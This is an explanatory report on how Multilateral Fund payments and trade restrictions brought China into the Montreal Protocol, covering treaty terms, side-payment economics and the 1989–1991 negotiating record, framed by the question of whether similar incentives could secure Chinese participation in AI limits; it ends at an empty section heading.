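# Multilateral Fund payments to China under the Montreal Protocol, and whether similar payments could secure Chinese participation in AI limits

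## The Montreal Protocol, its fund and what China agreed to

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to cut, and in most cases end, the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Since 1991, richer members have paid developing members' agreed costs of complying through the Multilateral Fund. China joined the treaty in 1991 and has received more from the Fund than any other country. It has phased out one family of chemicals the treaty controls, is phasing out a second, and accepted limits on a third in 2021.

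Did the payments bring China into the treaty and make it comply? Could money, technology or access do the same for an agreement on AI? AI limits would be restrictions that states agree to place on developing or deploying the most capable AI systems, such as caps on training, required safeguards or a halt. A state that accepted them would give up or delay some capabilities it could otherwise build.

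### Three families of chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were useful to industry because they don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, blow the bubbles in plastic foam, clean electronic parts and propel the contents of spray cans. Their stability makes them harmful, because the molecules reach the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

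Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) came next. They do much the same jobs as CFCs, but they contain hydrogen, so most of what is released breaks down before it reaches the ozone layer. The rest still carries chlorine there. A tonne of HCFC-22, for decades the standard refrigerant in home air conditioners, destroys about 5.5% as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11. HCFCs were therefore reasonable as a temporary replacement for CFCs but not as a permanent one.

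Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, a tonne of HFC has between 53 and 14,800 times the warming effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide, depending on the HFC. In 2016 world HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note from the UN office that serves the treaty, attributes that growth mainly to the replacement of CFCs and HCFCs, along with the spread of cooling appliances. So the ozone treaty had created much of the demand for HFCs. Without limits, annual HFC emissions were projected to rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

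The parties addressed this within the ozone treaty through the Kigali Amendment of October 2016. As of October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it. China makes the majority of the world's HFCs and of the equipment that runs on them, according to Climate Cooperation China, a Sino-German climate programme, so its membership matters more than most other parties'.

### What counts as production and consumption

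The limits fall on production and consumption, and both words have technical meanings. The definitions appear in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Production leaves out whatever a country destroys by an approved method, and whatever it uses up as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. For each family, a country weights every chemical by the harm it does and adds up the results:

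$$C = \sum_i w_i\,(P_i + M_i - X_i)$$

Here $P_i$, $M_i$ and $X_i$ are the tonnes of chemical $i$ that the country produces, imports and exports, and $w_i$ is the weight. For CFCs and HCFCs, the weight is ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is ozone damage relative to CFC-11, and the unit is the ODP tonne. A thousand tonnes of HCFC-22 equal 55 ODP tonnes. For HFCs, the weight is warming relative to carbon dioxide.

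Consumption doesn't include emissions. Gas that leaks from an old refrigerator adds nothing to a country's consumption, because the gas was counted when it was made or imported. A chemical sealed inside a finished product also doesn't count as an export. When a factory in Guangdong charges an air conditioner with refrigerant and ships it to Brazil, the refrigerant still counts toward China's consumption.

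The treaty also restricts trade with countries outside it. From 1 January 1990 each party had to ban imports of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties, and from 1 January 1993 it had to ban exports to them. The parties also had to draw up a list of products containing these chemicals and then ban imports of those products from non-parties. A non-party was exempt from the bans only if a meeting of the parties found that it was complying with the treaty's limits and had submitted data showing this.

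### Article 5 countries

Article 5 of the treaty gives developing countries easier terms. To qualify, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per head a year, weighted by ozone-depleting potential (ODP), either on the day the treaty took effect for it or at some point before 1 January 1999. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* says a qualifying country could delay the required cuts by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". During the delay, its consumption had to stay within the same 0.3 kilograms per head. That ceiling was generous for a populous country like China, which had roughly 1.15 billion people in 1991 and could have consumed about 345,000 ODP tonnes a year without exceeding it.

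For CFCs the delay, usually called the grace period, lasted more than ten years. The richer parties brought their end date forward to 1996, but the Article 5 countries' ten years still ran from the slower schedule agreed in 1990, so their end date stayed at 2010. After 1996, a producer in a rich country could still make CFCs for Article 5 countries, up to 15% of its 1986 output.

Each country's cuts are measured from a baseline, which is based on its own past production or consumption. For an Article 5 country, the CFC baseline is its average for 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per head if that is lower. The HCFC baseline is its average for 2009 and 2010. The HFC baseline is its average for 2020 to 2022 plus 65% of its HCFC baseline. The addition leaves room for factories that still had to move from HCFCs to HFCs.

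Article 5 also ties the poorer countries' duties to funding from the richer ones. The poorer countries' capacity to comply, and their compliance, "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. If an Article 5 country has taken all practicable steps and still can't meet a limit because the money or technology fell short, it may notify the secretariat. The parties then consider the matter at their next meeting, and until they do, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country over it.

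Article 5 sets no income level at which a country loses its status under the article. China passed the consumption test, which closed in 1999, and has kept Article 5 status throughout its economic growth since.

### The Multilateral Fund

The Fund was the richer countries' part of a bargain that the parties struck in London in 1990. Under the treaty's financial article (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 10*), the Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries' compliance through grants or cheap loans. Contributions to the Fund must come on top of other aid.

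Incremental cost means the extra cost of complying, net of savings. For example, a hypothetical refrigerator factory that gives up CFCs might spend $1.2 million on new foaming equipment and $50,000 on training, and save $150,000 on materials. Its incremental cost would be $1.1 million. If the owner doubles the factory's capacity at the same time, the owner pays for the expansion. The parties' list of eligible costs also includes patents, designs and royalties, early retirement of equipment, imports of substitutes, and adapting technology to local conditions. The incremental costs must be "agreed", which means that the applicant and the Fund's governing body negotiate the figure.

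That body is the Executive Committee, which has seven members from Article 5 countries and seven from the rest. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, the chair alternates each year between the two groups. The Committee decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose terms or approve funding without support from the other group. The Committee writes the rules on which projects qualify, approves all the larger ones and monitors the spending. Two of the seven Article 5 seats go to Asia and the Pacific. The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* lists India as a current member, but not China.

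The Committee does not run projects itself. Four implementing agencies run most of them with the recipient governments: the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank. Donor countries can also carry out some projects directly and count the cost towards what they owe.

Contributions follow the scale the UN uses to divide its own budget, except that no country pays more than 22% of the total. In practice this cap affects only the United States. Article 5 countries aren't obliged to pay, so the remaining countries' shares are increased to cover theirs, which would raise the American share to about 34% without the cap. The other donors make up the difference. On the scale for 2027–2029, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Scale of assessments, rates of exchange and average inflation rates* (2026), Japan is second with 12.6%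 and Germany third with 10.4%. The scale lists 49 countries, including Tajikistan and Uzbekistan but not China.

The Fund began as an interim arrangement for 1991 to 1993, which UNEP's executive director proposed in *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990). Its first budget, for those three years, was $240 million, and the parties have refilled it every three years since. *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's expert advisers on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, lists budgets between $450 million and $573 million for every period from 1994 to 2023. The budget for 2024–2026 rose to $965 million, much of it left over from earlier periods.

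By the Executive Committee's 97th meeting, in December 2025, the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries. That averages about $125 million a year over 35 years for the whole developing world, which is small by the standards of international finance. Slightly later, the Fund reported approvals of $4.49 billion and payments of $3.90 billion.

The parties agreed on a smaller budget of $695 million for 2027–2029 when they met in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat says $360 million of this is new money and $335 million carries over from earlier years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the expert panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, the new money is the least that donors have agreed to give since the Fund's first three years.

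### China's obligations and their dates

China took on its duties in steps, because each amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. It joined the Vienna Convention, the framework agreement behind the Protocol, in September 1989. According to the Ozone Secretariat, it acceded to both the Protocol and the London Amendment, which created the Fund, on 14 June 1991. It did not join the Copenhagen Amendment, which first brought HCFCs under control, until 2003. China accepted the Kigali Amendment on 17 June 2021, and the amendment took effect for it that September, according to *China Announces Plans for Domestic Regulatory and Policy Action on HFCs* by IGSD, an environmental law group in Washington.

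Each percentage below is a cut from that chemical family's baseline and must be in place from 1 January of the year given, unless the table lists another date.

| Date | Step | What it requires of China |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 1991 | Joins the Protocol and the London Amendment | Article 5 terms, with the right to funding |
| 1 July 1999 | CFC freeze | No more than the 1995–1997 average |
| 2005 | CFC cut | 50% |
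| 2007 | CFC cut | 85% |
| 2010 | End of CFCs | 100% |
| 2013 | HCFC freeze | No more than the 2009–2010 average |
| 2015 | HCFC cut | 10% |
| 2020 | HCFC cut | 35% |
| 2025 | HCFC cut | 67.5% |
| 2030 | HCFC cut | 97.5%, with the rest for servicing old equipment and a few special uses |
| 17 June 2021 | Accepts the Kigali Amendment | Limits on HFCs |
| 2024 | HFC freeze | No more than the 2020–2022 average plus 65% of the HCFC baseline |
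| 2029 | HFC cut | 10% |
| 2035 | HFC cut | 30% |
| 2040 | HCFCs: end of the servicing allowance; HFCs: cut | HCFCs 100%; HFCs 50% |
| 2045 | HFC cut | 80%, with no later step |

The Protocol phases out CFCs and HCFCs completely, but it lets China go on producing and consuming HFCs at a fifth of its baseline indefinitely. The Kigali Amendment split the Article 5 countries into two groups. China is in the earlier one, while India and nine others, mostly Gulf states, start with a freeze in 2028 and make their final cut in 2047. The richer countries began in 2019 and finish in 2036.

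When China accepted the Kigali Amendment, it declared that the easier terms of Article 5 would not apply to Hong Kong or Macao, according to the UN's notice of the acceptance, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2021).

The parties chose the baseline years, which would fix each country's allowance, in advance. They chose 1995–1997 for CFCs in 1987, 2009–2010 for HCFCs in 2007, and 2020–2022 for HFCs in 2016. Every tonne that a country produced or consumed in those years raised the level from which its later cuts would be measured, so an Article 5 country had some reason to use more of a chemical just before the limits began.

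## Economic theory: when paying a country to join a treaty works

An Article 5 country that raised its consumption during the baseline years was responding sensibly to the rules. Economists explain the decision to join a treaty in much the same way. A government compares what it gets by joining with what it gets by staying out, and it joins if

$$b + t + s \ge c$$

Here $c$ is the country's cost of complying, $b$ is the benefit it gets from its own cuts, $t$ is the payment it receives, and $s$ is the penalty it avoids by joining, such as a loss of trade. Economists call $t$ a side payment if the country would stay out without it.

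The ozone layer protects members and non-members alike, so a country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins. The condition therefore leaves that benefit out. This is also why countries are tempted to free-ride by letting others bear the cost.

### A worked example

Suppose a limit would cost a country $5 billion and bring it $2 billion in benefits, while the rest of the world would gain $20 billion. With no payment or penalty, the country stays out because joining would lose it $3 billion, even though the world as a whole would be $17 billion better off if it joined.

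A payment of 3 covers the country's net loss, and the others would pay up to 20, so any payment between 3 and 20 leaves both sides better off. At 4, the country comes out 1 ahead and the others 16 ahead. Where the payment falls in that range depends on bargaining, unless a rule sets it. If the payers covered the full cost of 5, as the Multilateral Fund's incremental-cost rule would suggest, the country would keep its benefit of 2 as a net gain.

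Suppose the treaty's members refuse to trade certain goods with outsiders, and this would cost the country 4. The left side of the condition becomes 2 + 4 = 6, which exceeds 5, so the country joins without any payment. It ends up 3 worse off than if nobody had written the treaty, but it joins because staying out would leave it 4 worse off.

### Barrett's account of the ozone treaty

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, developed this theory in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) and returned to the ozone treaty in later papers. Barrett (2009) explains in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that payment of incremental costs left developing countries no worse off for joining, while the threat of trade restrictions left every country worse off for staying out. With a payment of 3 and a penalty of 4, the country in the example breaks even if it joins and loses 4 if it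 doesn't.

Barrett argues that a penalty needs legitimacy, which is a reason to pay countries even when the penalty alone is enough to make them join. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) warns that using blunt trade restrictions to enforce an unfair agreement may only provoke retaliation. A country whose costs others have covered has less reason to object to the agreement as unfair.

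The threat also has to be believable, and trade sanctions often aren't, because they hurt the countries that impose them. The ozone treaty was unusual because cutting off trade was in its members' own interest. If members had stopped making CFCs but kept buying them from outsiders, production would have moved abroad, a problem known as leakage, and members would have lost business with little benefit to the ozone layer. Outsiders could therefore expect members to carry out the threat. According to Barrett, the parties never had to impose the restrictions. They did drop a planned ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, after experts found it impracticable.

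Barrett attributes the treaty's success only partly to its design. Ozone loss harms all countries, mainly through skin cancer deaths, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell the substitutes. In the condition, $b$ was therefore already high and $c$ low before anyone offered a payment.

This account is weakest on the size of the penalty for a country like China. A country that used CFCs but made none stood to lose its supply, whereas a producer could supply itself and perhaps other countries outside the treaty. As DeSombre (2000) argues in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, the producers could have formed a separate trading bloc, and the initial reluctance of China and India to join suggests that the trade restrictions weren't enough for them. Kerr (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental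 Agreements*, likewise judged it impossible to coerce the two countries through trade sanctions and diplomatic pressure alone. For such countries $s$ was small, at least for the chemicals themselves, though not for exports of refrigerators.

This gives payers a reason to start with the big producers. Once those countries join, the remaining outsiders have nowhere else to buy, so $s$ rises for all of them. Payments can also support threats more directly. Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated a climate agreement among trading countries and found that the threat of an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases an embargo would have held the agreement together, but members had no interest in carrying it out. Transfers among members sometimes made the threat credible again.

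### Who pays, and who holds out

This section has so far treated "the others" as a single actor, but they are many countries, each with its own reasons to let the rest pay. Suppose ten countries share the gain of 20 equally and split a payment of 3 equally, so each gains 2 and pays 0.3. Any one of them would do slightly better by paying nothing, provided the other nine still paid.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, studied which groups of countries would keep cooperating despite such temptations. They call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider by joining. In their model, stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Members can use transfers financed from their own gains to enlarge the coalition, even to include every country, but only if some countries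 commit to cooperating even where they would do better to defect.

That is a large assumption. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that once some countries have committed themselves, it follows almost trivially that transfers succeed. Commitment is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a self-enforcing agreement, as Carraro and Siniscalco themselves pointed out. The Multilateral Fund's fixed scale of contributions removes one excuse for not paying, since each donor knows its share in advance, but it can't force anyone to pay.

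Payments can also make the coalition smaller. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement*, show that a country has less incentive to join if it expects to be paid for cuts as an outsider. In their model, staying out has disadvantages, such as breaking a social norm or being excluded from trade agreements, and these grow with the number of members. Members may then pay outsiders just enough to make them willing to cut. Members must also pay for their own cuts, and a country avoids both expenses by staying out.

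Side payments can greatly reduce the number of countries that join. In an example with 100 countries, Hoel and Schneider find that 54 join without side payments and only three join with them. If the best outcome for the world would be a cut in emissions from 100 units to 40, emissions fall to about 82 units without payments and 98 with them. With eight countries or fewer, everyone joins with or without payments, so the damage in this example depends on there being many countries.

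In Hoel and Schneider's model, the money goes to countries that haven't joined the treaty, whereas the Multilateral Fund pays only parties to the Protocol, which have already accepted limits with deadlines. That rules out the exact form of holding out that Hoel and Schneider describe, but a country can still delay joining until the offer improves, or join and then delay its cuts until somebody pays for them.

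DeSombre saw signs that developing countries had little reason to limit ozone-depleting chemicals while they expected the Fund to cover their eventual phase-out, and the large producers expanded. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The rules allowed this until the Executive Committee required countries to show that their overall consumption would fall and stopped funding the conversion of plants built after mid-1995.

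Expansion also improves a country's bargaining position. If the country in the example doubled its planned output, the others might gain 40 instead of 20 from stopping it, so the most they would pay would double.

### Hidden costs

The payers in the example know that the limit costs the country 5. Real payers have to rely heavily on what the country and its firms tell them about the cost, and both have reason to exaggerate it.

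Suppose the payers don't know whether the country's cost is 5 or 9, so it needs a payment of either 3 or 7 to join. If they offer 7, it joins in both cases and their net gain is 13, but a low-cost country gets 4 more than it needed. If they offer 3, their net gain is 17 when the cost is low and zero when it is high. The smaller offer is better on average only if the chance of a low cost is above 13/17, or about 76%. When payers gain this much from the country joining, they should often accept some overpayment.

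Kerr reached a similar result in a formal model in which rich countries contract with a poorer one, using the Montreal Protocol as the running example. Countries with low costs end up with a surplus, while those with the highest costs get none. Kerr also found it more efficient to sign the contract before the poorer country learns its own costs, because at that point it has no private cost information to conceal.

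The other remedy is to check the costs that countries claim. DeSombre reports that the Fund's staff sent back project proposals they found inadequate. Paying a flat price without such checks can lead to gross overpayment. Barrett cites the example of carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making HCFC-22.

### Broken promises

One side has to act first. If the country converts its factories and the payers then refuse to pay, it has spent 5 for a benefit of 2 and loses 3. If the payers hand over 4 in advance and the country does nothing, they lose 4. Fear of either loss can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides.

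Paying in instalments reduces the risk. Suppose the payers divide the 4 into four parts and release each one after checking the latest cuts. If they break their promise, the country loses at most one part. The payers risk very little because they pay only for cuts already made. It also helps if the cuts are hard to undo. For example, a country that has dismantled a CFC plant can't cheaply restart production.

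Compliance is harder to check when nobody can trace pollution to its source. Petrakis and Xepapadeas designed a mechanism to hold countries to their agreed emissions even in this case (*Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*).

Economists have given less attention to payers who default. Kerr's model leaves this problem out, but Finus notes a large backlog of payments under environmental protocols that provide for transfers. Article 5 gives recipients some protection by linking compliance to funding.

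### When the payer is a rival

Hoel and Schneider note that the standard models assume each country cares only about its own welfare. Realist scholars of international relations dispute this assumption. They argue that no higher authority protects states from one another, so a state must also consider whether a rival will gain more and later use that advantage against it, a concern known as the problem of relative gains.

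The example can take this in. With a payment of $t$, the country's net gain is $t - 3$ and the others' is $20 - t$. Let each side subtract the other's gain from its own, multiplied by a weight $k$. The country then accepts the deal, and the others offer it, only if

$$(t - 3) - k(20 - t) \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad (20 - t) - k(t - 3) \ge 0$$

| Weight on the rival's gain ($k$) | Least the country accepts | Most the others pay | Width of the range |
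|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 16.6 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |

At a weight of 1, each side counts the other's gain as an equal loss of its own. Only a payment of exactly 11.5 is then acceptable, because it gives both sides the same gain of 8.5. Neither side sees any advantage in the deal, so even the smallest cost of negotiating would prevent it. At weights above 1, no payment is acceptable to both sides.

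If the country thinks this way but the others don't, a deal is still possible but expensive. The lowest payment the country will accept rises from 3 to 11.5, and the others will still pay up to 20.

A trade restriction doesn't make a deal between complete rivals workable, because they care only about the difference between their payoffs, so anything that helps one hurts the other. If the others can impose the penalty of 4 at no loss to themselves, there is still only one payment both sides would accept, though it falls from 11.5 to 9.5.

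Having third parties pay helps more. Suppose the rival gets only 6 of the gain of 20, and neutral countries get the other 14 and make the whole payment. At a weight of 0.5, any payment from 6 to 14 now works, a wider range than the 8.7 to 14.3 in the table. A fund with many donors therefore has an advantage over a payment from a rival. The form of payment also matters, because technology may strengthen the recipient by far more than it costs the donor to provide.

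CFCs probably gave countries less reason to worry about their relative position than AI would, because refrigerants have little bearing on military power and nobody could confidently say the same of AI. Even so, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) describes Indian fears of depending on foreign companies for CFC substitutes, a dependence that critics called green imperialism.

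### Telling the causes apart

A country that was paid to join a treaty and complied with it might have done so without the payment. If the example includes both a payment of 3 and a penalty of 4, the left side of the condition is 9, against a cost of 5. The country would still join if either the payment or the penalty were removed, but not if both were.

The date a country joined may therefore be weak evidence of whether money or trade pressure persuaded it. India signed in 1992, when it faced both a shrinking market for its CFCs and a promise of money, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The absence of sanctions also doesn't show that trade pressure failed, because an effective threat doesn't have to be carried out.

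The third possible explanation is self-interest. Some economists have argued that voluntary treaties only commit their members to what they would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the paths of CFC emissions with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion. Their comparison addresses whether the treaty made a difference, but not which part of it was responsible.

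More detailed evidence can separate the three, because each leads to different expectations.

| Evidence | If self-interest drove it | If trade pressure drove it | If payment drove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the country joins | Before anyone offers money, or soon after new science | As treaty members close their markets | Once the payers agree to a fund |
| What it bargains over | Faster cuts by everyone | Access to markets | The amount of money and who controls it |
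| Which firms switch first | Those with the cheapest substitutes | Exporters | Those with grants, even if they sell only at home |
| What happens when money is late | Cuts continue | Cuts continue | Cuts slow or stop |

Firms that sell only at home offer the clearest test of whether payments change behavior, because foreign customers can't pressure them to change. Pfluger distinguishes China's refrigerator makers, which had export markets to protect, from its foam makers, which sold mostly to Chinese buyers and needed the Fund's money to switch. But even a firm that sells only at home may wait for a grant either because it can't afford the change or because it knows the grant is coming. Distinguishing these cases requires data on what the change cost the firm and what it would have done without the grant.

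## Negotiating records: why China joined in 1991

A government, like a firm, may hold out because it can't afford the change or because it expects somebody else to pay for it. The records of the ozone talks show what China asked for, when it asked, and what the richer countries had conceded by the time it joined, but not what China would have done if they had refused. A government that meant to join anyway would still have asked for money, so a public demand is weak evidence of what it needed. Communications between its ministries are better evidence, as are periods when one possible motive changed and the others didn't.

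### China's decision to stay out

The Chinese government knew about research on ozone loss before 1987, so ignorance of the science doesn't explain China's absence that year. In 1984, Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began studying ozone loss and China's possible part in it. Her research led the head of the State Science and Technology Commission to send observers to a UNEP working group in Rome in May 1986, according to Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003), which draws on interviews with Chinese officials.

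In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the National Environmental Protection Agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of signing the Montreal Protocol. The ministries disagreed. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would force Chinese CFC plants, most of them new, to close. The State Planning Commission thought that China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs, and that the treaty would slow China's growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the refrigerator makers, wanted to sign because the treaty's members would stop buying Chinese refrigerators that contained CFCs if China stayed out.

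The 1987 treaty offered developing countries a ten-year delay and a general promise of help. The ministries agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid. This is the most direct evidence that payment mattered, because the ministries reached that position among themselves when they already knew about the trade restrictions. But Zhao interviewed the officials in 1997, after their agencies had spent years competing for control of the Fund's money in China, so they may have remembered the money as more decisive than it was.

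China's own interest in the ozone layer wasn't enough to make it join. Pfluger quotes a spokesman for the environmental agency who said that China, with 1.1 billion people, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down. The spokesman also said the call for modernization was "so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals.

The richer countries worried mainly about China's future output. In June 1990 the treaty's members still accounted for more than 90% of the world's production and consumption of the chemicals. But by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. In a May 1990 column, the environmental writer Meadows noted that India's CFC use was growing by 30% a year and that China planned to supply 200 million households with refrigerators. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level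 even if all four obeyed the treaty's rules for developing countries.

### The demand for a fund

In March 1989, at a conference in London, China's environment commissioner proposed an international fund under which industrialized countries would provide all the money and supply the costlier substitutes free of charge. Two months later, in Helsinki, Chinese delegates put a written proposal for a fund to the first meeting of the treaty's parties. India campaigned with China, and both argued that the countries that had caused the damage should pay to stop it. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of its CFCs.

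The Helsinki meeting referred the question to a working group, which met in Nairobi that August. UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) lists delegations from 22 parties and 12 countries outside the treaty, including China and India, so both helped write the terms on which they later joined. Some delegations wanted a trust fund that developed countries would be legally bound to pay into, and some wanted companies to transfer substitute technology without profit. Others preferred to use existing aid programmes.

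The group agreed that only parties to the treaty should receive support. One delegation objected that refusing money to countries outside the treaty that were trying to give up CFCs could be counterproductive, but the rest saw the rule as an incentive to join. The chairman summarized the purposes of the money as compensating countries for their incremental costs and inducing them to adhere to the treaty. The negotiators therefore intended it as what economists call a side payment.

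They also settled the funding before the obligations. UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting* describes a drafting session in Geneva in March 1990, where the group on developing countries left the legal wording of their amendments open until the talks on finance finished.

### The American reversal

The United States nearly ended the plan on 9 May 1990. UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Third Meeting* (1990) records that "one delegation" in Geneva wanted the World Bank to use its existing resources to help developing countries, without obliging donors to contribute more. The Christian Science Monitor's opinion article *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking* (June 1990) identifies the country as the United States and blames White House staff and the budget office for overruling the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency.

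Every other delegation that spoke on the point supported new money. China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, issued a joint statement of "deep dismay" and insisted on grants from a fund that the parties would control. The World Bank's representative did not support the American position either, saying the Bank would take responsibility for the projects only if the funding was additional.

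The American share was small, at $25 million to $75 million over three years according to the Monitor article. The US government was more worried about the precedent. It had some reason to be, because Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, had told the Nairobi meeting that the ozone arrangements would probably serve as the blueprint for paying countries to control greenhouse gases.

American allies lobbied hard, and the White House gave way on 15 June, less than two weeks before the London meeting. *Statement by Chief of Staff Sununu* (Sununu, 1990) proposed a fund run by the World Bank and gave three reasons why ozone was a special case: scientists understood the cause, the planned cuts would solve the problem, and the cost was reasonable and predictable. The amended treaty includes the disclaimer the United States wanted, stating that its financial mechanism is "without prejudice" to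 future arrangements on other environmental issues.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the 1987 treaty, described industrialized countries' change of mind more generally in his book *Ozone Diplomacy*. He wrote that "the promises of Montreal would have to be translated into tangible assistance" (quoted in Zhao and Ortolano).

### What the London meeting agreed

The parties met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990, with 42 non-member states also attending. The parties made several changes at the meeting.

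| Term | 1987 treaty | After London |
|---|---|---|
| Final cut in CFCs | 50% | 100% |
| Delay for Article 5 countries | Ten years | Ten years |
| Money | A general promise of aid | A fund to meet all agreed incremental costs |
| CFC exports to non-parties from 1993 | A ban for Article 5 parties only | A ban for every party |

The ban on exports to non-members matters more than its place in the table suggests. Under the 1987 text, a non-member might still have been able to buy CFCs from European or American producers after 1993. The London text banned those sales.

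The two sides also had to settle who would control the fund. The United States wanted the World Bank to administer it, while several delegations had argued for UNEP and feared that ozone would be a low priority at a general lender. The negotiators compromised by putting the Executive Committee in charge of policy and inviting the World Bank to manage the investment programme under the Committee's authority.

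Accounts of the interim fund often describe it as $160 million, plus $80 million if China and India joined. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) confirms both sums but does not tie the increase to either country by name. The fund's terms of reference set it at $160 million for three years and allowed an increase of up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol."

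The drafters almost certainly had China and India in mind. Tolba told the meeting that two of the newly industrializing nations still outside the treaty held over a third of mankind, and that there could be no meaningful protocol without incentives for such nations. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if "other major consumers" joined. The countries are named in the American statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 7671p*, which authorized up to $30 million for 1991 to 1993 and up to $30 million more "If China and India become Parties." The two sums total $60 million, which was the American share, a quarter, of the enlarged $240 million fund.

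The donors tied part of their money to Chinese and Indian membership, and several did so separately. This is good evidence that they thought they were paying for membership, but weaker evidence of why China joined, since donors can misjudge what motivates another government.

Neither country signed in London. The Indian delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries, that the new text met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. The Chinese delegate said that useful progress had been made and that he would recommend ratification.

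### The clause that tied compliance to money

Article 5(5) protected developing countries in the London bargain by making their compliance depend on finance and technology. A country that promises to give up a chemical by 2010 needs some assurance that donors will still be paying in 2005.

An earlier draft, which Tolba proposed in May 1990, went further and made developing countries' obligation to follow the schedule "subject to" finance and technology. Under that wording, a government could have argued that its duty lapsed whenever a payment fell short. The final text keeps the duty and describes the capacity to meet it as dependent on finance and technology.

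A country that reports a shortfall in help is protected from non-compliance proceedings only until the parties next meet. The parties can extend that period, but the donors could block an extension because the vote follows the same rule as the Executive Committee's. Article 5(8) also required the parties to review by 1995 whether the money and technology had arrived, and to revise the developing countries' schedule if necessary.

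Technology was harder to promise. Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the London meeting, told Parliament that governments couldn't guarantee its transfer because they didn't own it (Hansard 1990). Instead, a developing country that received too little could bring the matter back to the other parties. Patten thought developing countries found the agreement acceptable because of this link between compliance and technology.

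China treated the clause as a condition even though the lawyers had softened it. In 1996 its government stated that it would meet the treaty's requirements provided that "sufficient funds are made available" and the technology arrived. The clause probably worked more as a standing threat than as a legal defence. If the donors stopped paying, they would be the first to break the treaty, and would then have to accuse the largest producers in the developing world of breaking it.

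### Accession

China deposited its instrument of accession on 14 June 1991, after the National People's Congress approved it. Its delegate announced this the following week at the parties' meeting in Nairobi. At that meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991), the parties raised the interim fund from $160 million to $200 million. The $40 million increase was half the sum held in reserve. The other half, which brought the first budget to $240 million, was presumably for India.

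India attended the same meeting as a non-party and acceded on 19 June 1992. The meeting reports rule out Pfluger's account, in which both countries signed on consecutive days in June 1990. The year between the two accessions is useful evidence because the offer of money was open to both countries from the same date.

When China joined, it was relying on donors' promises to pay. By June 1991 the fund had received only $12.7 million of the $53.3 million that donors had pledged for the year. Only two states had ratified the London Amendment, which needed twenty ratifications to take effect, so Article 5(5) was not yet in force. China could risk trusting the donors because its first cap on CFCs was eight years away. If the money hadn't come, China would have found out long before it had to close a factory.

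### Four other explanations

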